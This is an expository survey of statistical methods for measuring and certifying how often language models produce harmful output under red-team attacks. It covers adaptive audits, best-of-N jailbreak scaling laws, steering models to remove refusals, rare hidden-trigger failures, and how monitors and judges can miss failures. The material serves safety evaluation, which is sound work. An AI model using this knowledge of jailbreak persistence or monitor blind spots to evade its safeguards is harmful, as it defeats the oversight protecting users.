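A tester can also learn from results, by choosing each new case based on earlier ones and stopping once the evidence seems strong enough. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals and p-values lose their guarantees under such stopping rules. The tester can instead use an e-process, a running score. If the hypothesis being tested is true, the score's expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester stops. By Ville's inequality, a tester who rejects the hypothesis as soon as the score reaches 1/β has a probability of at most β of rejecting it wrongly. The martingale for a single attacker works this way.

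Adaptive testing can even estimate an average if the tester controls the selection. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) pick questions from a fixed list, using a rule that gives every question a known, positive chance of being next. They predict each answer from earlier models' records, then correct the predictions using each observed prediction error divided by the chance of picking that question. This yields a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with the stated confidence, no matter how the tester decides when to stop. On some of their synthetic datasets, picking questions uniformly at random gave narrower intervals than adaptive selection.

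Nobody knows such selection probabilities for a person who invents attacks. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) therefore test two opposed hypotheses instead of estimating the average. The model's null is that the system meets a target score in every group of inputs that makes up at least some minimum share of the population, 5% in their experiments. The auditor's null is that the auditor will find a group below the target by attempt m and sample only from failing groups after that. Rejecting the model's null shows that a failing group exists, and rejecting the auditor's null means that the system has passed this particular audit.

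The simplest e-process compares how likely each answer is under two possible accuracy rates. Suppose the target accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that the accuracy in a suspicious group is only 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a right one by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the true accuracy is 85%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1. Four wrong answers in a row bring the score to 51, past the threshold of 20 for 95% confidence. The auditor may switch groups at any time, because no sequence of bets has a positive expected gain if every group meets the target.

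More elaborate versions estimate the failure rate during the audit instead of fixing the 60% in advance. They can also spread the bets over different starting points, so that a slow start doesn't ruin the score.

An auditor can report a failing group at any time but has to wait to declare a pass. Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid test has at most probability β of declaring a pass before attempt m, even when a pass is deserved. An auditor who has found nothing by attempt m − 1 may still find a failing group at attempt m, and the earlier results would be the same either way. Their test for a pass therefore starts at attempt m. With m = 40, a target of 85% and a bet on 95%, the test needs 27 right answers in a row to declare a pass, so the earliest possible pass is at attempt 66.

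The auditor can test the two hypotheses together without dividing β between them, because they can't both be true. Both may still be false, since an auditor may miss a failing group, or find one and then leave it. A pass shows only that the auditor didn't stay in failing groups after attempt m.

To conclude that the system has no failing group, Zhou and colleagues must assume a strong auditor, one whose choices eventually settle on groups below the target whenever a failing group exists. Under this assumption, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows without limit, but the theorem doesn't establish how large m must be. Some learning algorithms have been proven to satisfy the assumption, while teams of human red teamers have not. Zhou and colleagues warn against global claims based on weak auditors.

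Their first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, with simulated right and wrong answers. Accuracy in biology and physics always met the 85% target. Accuracy in chemistry was 92–96% with no simulated flaw, and 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77% with one, depending on its size. The adaptive auditor retrained a small set of neural networks after each answer and sampled questions they predicted the system would get wrong. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, with m = 40, and the researchers repeated every setting 100 times.

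An auditor who knew where the flaw was could detect it in as few as 15–25 questions. When the auditor didn't know, the most powerful test both estimated the failure rate and spread its bets over different starting points. Auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed flawed systems. When there was no flaw, no method reported one, and pass rates were high. The better adaptive auditors needed substantially more questions to declare a pass, because they kept finding the system's weaker areas.

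The second experiment audited a real language model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. People had labeled 81 notes in each of 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline matched their labels 88% of the time, above the target of 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories and was below the target in 11 of them. The adaptive auditor had no advance information about which categories were weak, but it sampled them more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. The same test as before detected the problem most often and with the fewest notes, apart from an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance.

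These audits are fast because the flaws are large. If the target were a failure rate of at most 0.1%, even a bet on zero failures would multiply the score by only 1/0.999 per clean answer. Passing would then take 2,995 clean answers in a row after attempt m, as many as for a fixed system. The hypothesis also excludes flaws that affect less than 5% of inputs.

### Forecasting success over many attempts

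Developers sometimes want to predict what an attacker with 1,000 or 10,000 attempts would achieve from a test with 100. This requires a statistical model. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose one called SABER. It is a beta-binomial model, like the one for related prompts, in which each harmful request forms a group of independent attempts. Let a and b be the parameters of its beta distribution. For large n, the share of requests that survive n attempts is then roughly

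C · n^(−a), with C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones behind, so the share of surviving requests falls more and more slowly. The developer estimates a from the test and extrapolates from the survival rate at the largest n tested.

The researchers tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple method that treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate. The simple method assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. In one case, the simple method predicted 77.2%, SABER predicted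 89.4%, and the measured share was 92.6%.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to a prompt's letters and capitalization succeeded less often than a trained attack on one attempt, but more often over 15.

The beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. SABER's accuracy is therefore an empirical finding about these attacks, not a guarantee. The method also cannot estimate a if no attempt in the test succeeds.

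Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) later disputed the shape of the curve in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They also assume that attempts on a given request are independent, but they add an exponential factor, so the surviving share is roughly C · n^(−ν) · e^(−μn). The value of μ depends on the most resistant requests. If some are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the surviving share follows a power law like SABER's. If every request has at least some fixed chance of success on each attempt, μ is positive and the surviving share falls much faster. In their experiments, adding adversarial text to the prompt produced the exponential pattern in weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law.

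Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attributes the exponential pattern to the limited number of requests in the test. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once all the others have succeeded, the curve depends only on that request and becomes exponential. In Biroli's model, the exponent grows with the number of attempts. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 altered versions of each of 400 requests and used it to predict the surviving share at up to 10,000 versions. On two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while those from SABER's beta distribution were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

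The disagreement is about requests that succeed far less than once in 100 attempts, which a test of 100 attempts can barely distinguish from requests that never succeed. Several curves can fit the test results equally well but diverge at 10,000 attempts. The exponential ending is real, whatever its cause, for a developer who cares only about a fixed list of requests.

The judge also affects the forecast. In a human audit of answers from one of the Qwen models, only 14% of those Biroli's main judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Biroli's curve extrapolated well with either judge, but it predicts how often the judge will flag an answer, which may be far from the rate of real harm.

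All three of these models assume that every attempt on a request has the same chance of success, so none of them describes an attacker who learns. Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that refine a prompt step by step.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a patient relapses, doesn't need that assumption. It estimates the hazard, the probability that attempt t succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) studies attackers who work through a series of strategies, and compares the hazard across languages while allowing each harmful goal its own baseline. The hazard is an average of pₜ over the campaigns that are still unsuccessful, so it can rise as attackers learn.

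Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent each of 60 harmful prompts to three small models up to ten times with identical wording. After ten attempts, 93% of the prompts had not succeeded against Qwen 3 4B, 90% against Llama 3.2 3B and 48% against Phi-3 Mini. The hazard, meaning the chance that a prompt succeeds on the next attempt if it has failed so far, was roughly constant for the first two models and fell for Phi-3 Mini. The exact percentages are uncertain because the judge disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of cases on a separate dataset.

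The hazard can fall even if the model doesn't become more resistant. Suppose half of the prompts have a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the other half never succeed. The hazard is 25% at the first attempt, 17% at the second and 10% at the third, because the prompts that can succeed drop out once they do, although no prompt's chance has changed. The same effect can hide learning if the attackers' improvement offsets the loss of these prompts.

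The history of a conversation can predict when it will fail. In *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), conversations that had drifted most lasted a median of about four rounds, compared with about eight for those that had drifted least. Failure there meant an inconsistent answer, not a harmful one, and the conversations ended after about eight rounds. A survival curve can't extend past the longest campaign in the data without a further assumption. For 60 attackers with 50 attempts each, the curve ends at attempt 50, and the data don't constrain the hazard at attempt 51.

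## Failures too rare to appear in the sample

A failure that happens once in a million uses has a 99.7% chance of not appearing in 3,000 trials, but it would happen about 1,000 times in a service with M = 1 billion uses. Running 3,000 trials without a failure gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. A developer who needs a much lower limit has to run many more trials, use other evidence or learn more from each trial.

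### What direct testing can establish

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They then work out how much a failure-free test can show. If an assessor has no prior information and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

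t₀/(t₀ + t).

The system therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has, so a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion-hour test. The uniform prior gave almost the same formula for the chatbot. A strong prior belief can make up for a short test, but the conclusion then comes from the belief. An assessor who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours after testing for only 1,000 hours essentially has to believe it before the test.

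Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also checked whether the trend during debugging could replace such long tests. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bug fixes. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

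Debugging slows down because frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer who patches a chatbot after each successful attack should likewise expect each new failure to be rarer and take longer to find.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that run much faster in testing than in use. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Chatbot developers have a similar advantage because they can run many conversations in parallel. A large company could conceivably generate the roughly three billion failure-free conversations needed to show that p is at most one in a billion.

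The judge would then become the main obstacle. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, people would have to check three million answers. If it never recognized a certain kind of failure, no number of conversations would reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the same point about ordinary software in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*. Cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test setup and the program that checks the results mattered more. They also rejected claims that they had set a universal limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, because the achievable limit depends on the system and the evidence.

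### Combining a clean test with a limited belief

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor specify only part of the prior distribution for p. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states a confidence θ that p is no higher than an engineering goal g, and a floor below which p cannot lie. Many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence that p is at most ε, so all the others give at least that much confidence.

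After N clean trials, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at g and the rest just above ε. The confidence that p is at most ε is then at least

θ(1 − g)^N / [θ(1 − g)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)^N].

Suppose a developer is 80% confident before the test that p is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000. This takes about 17,300 clean trials, compared with 29,956 for the ordinary bound. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, but the comparison shows how much testing the prior belief replaces. After 3,000 clean trials, confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 has risen from 80% to 84%.

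A single failure sharply reduces the guaranteed confidence, because the worst prior then puts the 80% at the floor, where a failure is almost impossible. With a floor of one in a billion, one failure in 3,000 trials reduces the confidence from 84% to 0.003%. With a floor of one in a million, the confidence falls to 3%. The developer therefore has to justify the floor as carefully as the 80%.

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that θ could come from verifying a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle. A language model developer might instead base θ on earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini apply the uniform prior to past projects. After three successes in three projects, the chance that the next one fails is 1/5, so three earlier models that met the goal would justify a θ of 80%. But the developer would need to know that those models had met a goal of 1 in 100,000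 and that the new model is similar enough to them for their record to apply.

The method's guarantee therefore depends on the stated belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the approach to the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. The quality of the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. In the paper's example, the monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records the four errors but not their types, even someone trying to use the data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

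### Sampling where failures are likely

Suppose a developer knows that all of a chatbot's failures involve one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 10,000 uses. The developer runs all 3,000 trials on requests of that kind and none fails. The failure rate within the region is at most 0.1%, so the overall rate is at most

10^−4 × 10^−3 = 10^−7.

Ordinary sampling would need about 30 million trials without a failure to establish this limit. The region's share of deployment also needs an upper limit. If the developer found 100 requests from the region in a random sample of a million, and allowed each of the two limits a 2.5% chance of error, the overall limit would rise to 1.5 × 10^−7.

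If some failures lie outside the region, the claimed limit is not valid. Failures elsewhere at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would make p about 100 times that limit, and the 3,000 trials could not reveal them because all were inside the region. Testing outside as well brings back the original problem that rare failures are unlikely to appear in the sample. With 1,500 clean trials inside and 1,500 outside, the limit without any assumption about the region is 0.2%, twice as high as from 3,000 ordinary trials. Testing some cases more often means testing others less often, and the failures may be among those others. Unless the developer knows something about where the failures are, no choice of sampling distribution can improve on the ordinary limit after a clean run.

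Importance sampling applies the same idea when the test does produce failures. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in deployment and Q(x) its probability in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the case fails and 0 otherwise. The developer draws N cases from Q and computes

p̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Developers use the same likelihood ratio, P/Q, to reweight test results. If half of 3,000 trials fall inside the region from the example and half outside, a failure inside has a weight of 10^−4/0.5, or 0.0002. With 30 failures inside and none outside, the estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.0002/3,000, or two in a million. A single failure outside would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate more than 300-fold.

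The estimate is unbiased (it equals p on average over repeated tests) as long as Q gives some probability to every case that can fail in deployment. But a single estimate can still be unreliable, because if the test rarely includes an important kind of failure, most estimates will be too low and a few far too high.

### Learning which questions fail

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure how often language models make mistakes on easy mathematics. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. The researchers took nine problems from a set of grade-school exercises and varied the names and numbers in each to produce about 100,000 versions. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting. They took a majority vote over several answers to each version and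 counted a wrong vote as a failure.

The failures were highly concentrated. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. To find such patterns automatically, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which first samples all names and numbers equally often, then raises the probability of those that appear in failures and samples again. After ten rounds, they mixed the learned distribution with the original one, which limits the weights and ensures that every version can still be sampled.

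The saving is the number of answers that ordinary sampling needs for an interval of a given width, divided by the number that importance sampling needs. It depended heavily on the problem and on the number of votes:

| Model and problem | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, problem 6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 156 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, problem 0 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 16.4 |
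| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, problem 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

More votes filter out random slips and leave the mistakes that a model makes consistently, which are easier to target. When failures are spread out, as in problem 4, the method offers no advantage. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may also be less effective for single answers, which chatbot users normally get.

These results are estimates with approximate 99% intervals. The researchers could check the intervals against a billion resampled answers, and they reported only settings in which the intervals contained the true value close to 99% of the time. A developer with only one sample cannot check them this way. The evidence at the five-nines level came from the ordinary binomial bound. Some combinations of model and problem produced no failures in a million sampled answers, so the bound puts their failure rates below 0.00053%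 with 99% confidence.

The method also needs a known P. Every version of these problems was equally likely by design, but nobody can write down the probability of each prompt that a chatbot's users might send. A developer could use the method within a set of templates, but the estimate would apply only to those templates.

### The failure probability of one prompt

The probability P is known exactly if the prompt is fixed and only the model's answer is random. Each prompt x then has its own failure probability p(x), and the overall rate p is the average of p(x) over the prompts in deployment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one answer per prompt can be misleading. They gave five small models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, that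 answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

To estimate these small probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They create it by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations to make refusals less likely. For each answer y, they compute its probability under both versions by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The estimate is the average of

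f(y) × (probability of y under the original model)/(probability of y under the unsafe version).

If the unsafe version is too different from the original, it writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, and the weights vary greatly. The researchers therefore blend the two models' token probabilities, or have the unsafe version write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. They choose the settings using the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests.

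With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests whose ordinary answers included no failures. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 ordinary answers can't confirm.

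Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The unsafe version gives the first kind 20% of the time and the second kind 1 time in 100,000. In 99.5% of tests with 500 answers, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about half the true value. In nearly all the other tests, it appears once, with a weight of 10, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but a developer who sees one of the low ones can't tell that anything is missing.

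The method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-message requests to models that don't reason before answering. An estimate of p(x) also applies only to the prompt's exact wording. The researchers had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for one of its paraphrases it was 19%.

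### Lower bounds that hold with certainty

Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers and add up the probabilities of the harmful branches they find, which gives a proven lower bound on p(x) instead of an estimate. Their algorithm repeatedly expands the most promising branch, judged by its probability and by how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers. Once the text so far counts as harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the algorithm adds the whole branch's probability to the total and stops exploring it.

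For example, suppose the search finds one harmful branch with a probability of 0.0002 and a separate one with a probability of 0.00005. Then p(x) is certain to be at least 0.00025, provided the judge is right that both are harmful. In three of the experiments, the judge labeled an answer harmful if it contained any term from a short list.

Nazeri and colleagues gave their search and ordinary sampling the same budget of about 1,000 generated tokens. For one harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 1, sampling produced no failure and gave an upper limit of 5.2% on the probability of failure, while the search proved a lower limit of about 4 in 10 million. For a related request to Phi-4, the upper limit was 26% and the lower limit was 2 in 100 trillion. In each case, the true probability could be anywhere between the two limits.

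A lower bound on the failure probability can show that a system fails a safety requirement, but not that it meets one. If the developer tolerates a failure probability of one in a million on a prompt and the search proves that it is at least ten in a million, the system certainly fails the requirement. If the search proves only a bound of one in a billion, the unexplored branches may still hold almost any probability of harm. Even a bound of zero may only mean that the search missed the harmful outputs.

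The same tree could in principle supply a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer. The developer would add up the probabilities of complete harmless answers and subtract the total from 1. To prove a limit of one in a million, the search would have to find harmless answers that account for 99.9999% of the probability. This is infeasible for long answers. If a model's most likely token has a probability of 95% at each of 100 steps, the resulting answer has a probability of only 0.6%.

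### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer can try to predict a rare failure from a trend instead of measuring it. Early work was narrow. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a model choose one particular token. They used formally specified input distributions, and importance sampling worked best of the methods they tested.

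Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the failure probabilities of individual prompts to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. They convert each p(x) into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)),

which rises with p(x). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is close to a straight line at the high end. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend it to the score that only 1 prompt in n should exceed and convert that score back into a probability.

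Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a failure probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and extending the line assumes that it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. This gives a forecast of 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A set of 10,000 prompts may therefore include one with a substantial failure probability even if every prompt in the test looked nearly safe.

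In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models, and mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling whole answers. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time.

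The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Both figures are far above the 5% allowed for a 95% upper bound. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment matches the harmful sentence. With 1,000 test prompts, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the worst prompt was only a factor of 1.5.

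All these results assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and none of the deployments was more than about 1,000 times larger than its test. A forecast for billions of prompts would extend the line well beyond the range the researchers checked. The line is fitted to ten points, so a different test sample can change the forecast considerably.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their importance sampling estimates. They used 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the worst failure probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, which would make the task easier than predicting the worst failure probability among new requests.

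### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri start from a version of the model in which the failure is common (*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, 2026). They use Qwen 3 4B and a copy with the internal feature associated with refusal removed. At each step, both versions score every possible next token. The researchers blend these scores with a weight α, where α = 0 gives the unsafe copy and α = 1 gives the original. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at several values of α, then extend the trend to α = 1.

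The trend was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale wherever the compliance rate was below 50%. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.5, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7, extending the line to the original model at α = 1 gives a forecast of one in a million. This doesn't require sampling a million answers, because every measurement comes from a blend that fails fairly often.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on HarmBench requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to identify which of these requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 answers. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer answers. It also beat importance sampling, although they drew the importance samples from the unsafe copy itself and not from a tuned blend like the one Angell and colleagues use.

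This comparison also used AUROC, which measures only ranking. A method can rank requests perfectly and still estimate every probability at a tenth of its true value. Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold in other settings. Their method therefore gives a forecast with no stated limit on its error, though the forecast is useful for deciding which prompts to test more heavily.

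### Failures with a separate cause

Extrapolation works only if the rare failures share a cause with the common ones. Suppose a second cause makes the model comply 1 time in 10,000, whatever the value of α. At α = 0.7 this raises the measured rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, too little to notice. The forecast at α = 1 is still about one in a million, but the true rate is 100 times higher.

A failure may also leave no trace in ordinary outputs. For example, a model might always fail when a prompt contains one particular serial number, which appears in 1 in 10 million prompts. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of not including it. The ten worst prompts in that test show only how often the model's normal refusals break down. Steering or blending the model makes it more willing to comply with the test prompts but doesn't add the serial number to any of them, so every forecast could fit the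 data perfectly and still miss the failure.

Engineers in other fields can often rely on continuity. A structure that carries twice the expected load will probably carry the expected one, so they can test under extra stress and build in a margin. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this reasoning doesn't transfer to software, because software fails on specific, unobvious combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. The trends in these experiments show that language models do behave smoothly in some respects, but a trend in one kind of failure is not evidence about another kind with a different cause.

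A developer can search for hidden failures directly, by optimizing prompts or fine-tuning the model to bring them out. Jones and colleagues point out that a developer who does this may find failures too rare to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place. If the test prompts come from deployment and the judge would recognize the failure, the ordinary bound of about 3/N also covers hidden triggers, because it makes no assumption about causes. Lowering the bound to the serial number's true rate of 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

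## Writing the claim and checking someone else's

An invented example shows how a developer can get from raw counts to a claim it can publish. The developer draws 3,000 red-team attempts independently from a library of attacks and runs each in a fresh session. A judge marks the harmful answers, and the developer sets a monitor's threshold at the highest value that still flags all of them. A failure is a harmful answer that the monitor doesn't flag, so N is 3,000 and k is 0. Three further steps turn this count into a statement about deployment, and each adds an assumption:

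| Step | Upper limit | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No failure in 3,000 attempts | 0.10% at 95% confidence | The attempts are i.i.d., and the developer tuned only the threshold on them |
| The judge detects 90% of failures | 0.11% | The judge is as good at spotting failures that get past the monitor as at spotting others |
| No attack is more than 10 times likelier in deployment | 1.1% | Every attack in deployment could have appeared in the test |
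| Attackers make a million attempts | About 11,000 expected failures | The system stays the same, and attackers don't learn from earlier attempts |

The second assumption is easy to overlook. If the judge and the monitor use the same underlying model, they may miss the same failures. If the judge detected only 30% of the failures that get past the monitor, the limit for deployment would be 3.3%, not 1.1%.

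The 11,000 is an upper limit on the expected number of failures in a million attacks, not a forecast. If one conversation in 1,000 contains an attack, a million attacks correspond to a billion conversations.

### Dividing the permitted error

The table treats the judge's 90% as exact. Suppose the developer estimated it from 200 labeled failures, of which the judge caught 180. As in the earlier correction for an uncertain detection rate, splitting the 5% error equally between the two estimates raises the limit from the attempts to 0.123%. The lower limit on the detection rate is 85%, so the limit for deployment becomes

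0.123%/0.85 × 10 = 1.45%,

or about 14,500 expected failures in a million attempts. The chance that at least one of the two limits is wrong is at most the sum of their errors, so the 95% holds even if the estimates are related.

The shares don't have to be equal. With 4% for the attempts and 1% for the judge, the limit falls to 1.28%, but the developer has to choose the split before seeing the results. The factor of 10 gets no share because it is an assumption, but it would need one if the developer estimated it from data.

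With the equal split, the developer could publish this:

> We drew 3,000 attempts independently from attack library A and tuned only the monitor's threshold on them. With 95% confidence, at most 1.5% of attack attempts in deployment will produce a harmful answer that the monitor doesn't flag. This assumes that no kind of attack is more than 10 times as likely in deployment as in library A, and that our judge detects unflagged failures at the same rate as it detected the 200 failures we labeled. The limit doesn't cover later versions of the model or monitor, or attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

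A developer who certifies several harm categories must also divide β among them. Suppose the developer tests a fixed system in ten categories, with 3,000 separate attempts in each and no failures. If each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 40%. Reducing each limit's chance of being wrong to 0.5% raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.18%, as when choosing among ten builds. To keep every limit at 0.1%, the developer needs about 5,300 clean attempts per category.

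No division is necessary if all the categories share one sample. When 3,000 attempts from a single population produce no failure of any kind, the overall failure rate is at most 0.1%, and the rate for each category can't exceed the overall rate. But these limits are shares of all attempts, so they are of little use for judging a category that the sample rarely targets.

### A reviewer's checklist

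A reviewer can check someone else's claim in the following order, because an early fault often makes the later questions irrelevant.

1. Did the developer define a failure before the test? A warning sign is a debate about the definition after someone reports a success. When a researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only public information. Anthropic may be right, but readers can't check this against a definition written afterward.
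2. Does the claim cover the system people actually use? Look for traffic that bypasses the safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A limit on the filters' miss rate would not have applied to those chats.
3. What is one trial? Hours of testing, money spent or a total number of requests can't replace N.
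4. Are the trials related? The sign is a large N from a few templates, scenarios or testers, with no estimate of their correlation.
5. Were the attempts new to the system? A report that earlier successful attacks no longer work describes a repair, and those attempts don't count toward N.
6. How good is the judge? Be suspicious of an automated judge with no published detection rate, or one whose errors people checked only among the answers it flagged.
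7. Does the limit follow from N and k? "No failures found" without a limit is incomplete, but a reviewer who knows N can divide 3 by it.
8. What links the test to deployment? The fault shows when a claim mentions users but includes no assumption about how their requests relate to the test.
9. Can attackers learn? A rate per attempt doesn't support a claim about determined attackers.
10. Do the errors add up to β? Several 95% limits combined into one 95% claim mean that nobody divided the error.

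### Reporting fields and nine disclosures

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields that a developer would complete for each model and harm category before using a result with no failures in a safety argument. They fall into five groups:

- the harm category, the way testers tried to produce the harm, and the unit that counts as one trial
- N, k, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation between related trials and the resulting effective sample size
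- an exact upper limit from the raw counts, and a second limit that models the correlation
- the smallest difference the test could detect, its chance of detecting it, the success rates against unsafe and acceptable models, and how far the result shifts the odds
- the claim the test supports, its resemblance to deployment, the results on reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks, and whether the failure may be too rare for any feasible test

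If a failure may be too rare for the tests to detect, Kaur wants the developer to state that tests without failures can't certify the category, and to name the other evidence it relies on. For example, after a run on AdvBench with no failures, the developer may claim a tenfold shift in the odds toward safety if the failure rate in question is 1%. If the rate in question is 1 in 10,000, the developer may claim only that the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%. Kaur considers the tenfold claim stronger than anything in current system cards (developers' public reports on a model's testing).

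The template lacks fields for the judge's detection rate and for whether the developer tuned the safeguard on the same attempts. A reviewer needs both in the invented example, and without them could accept a limit that is several times too low.

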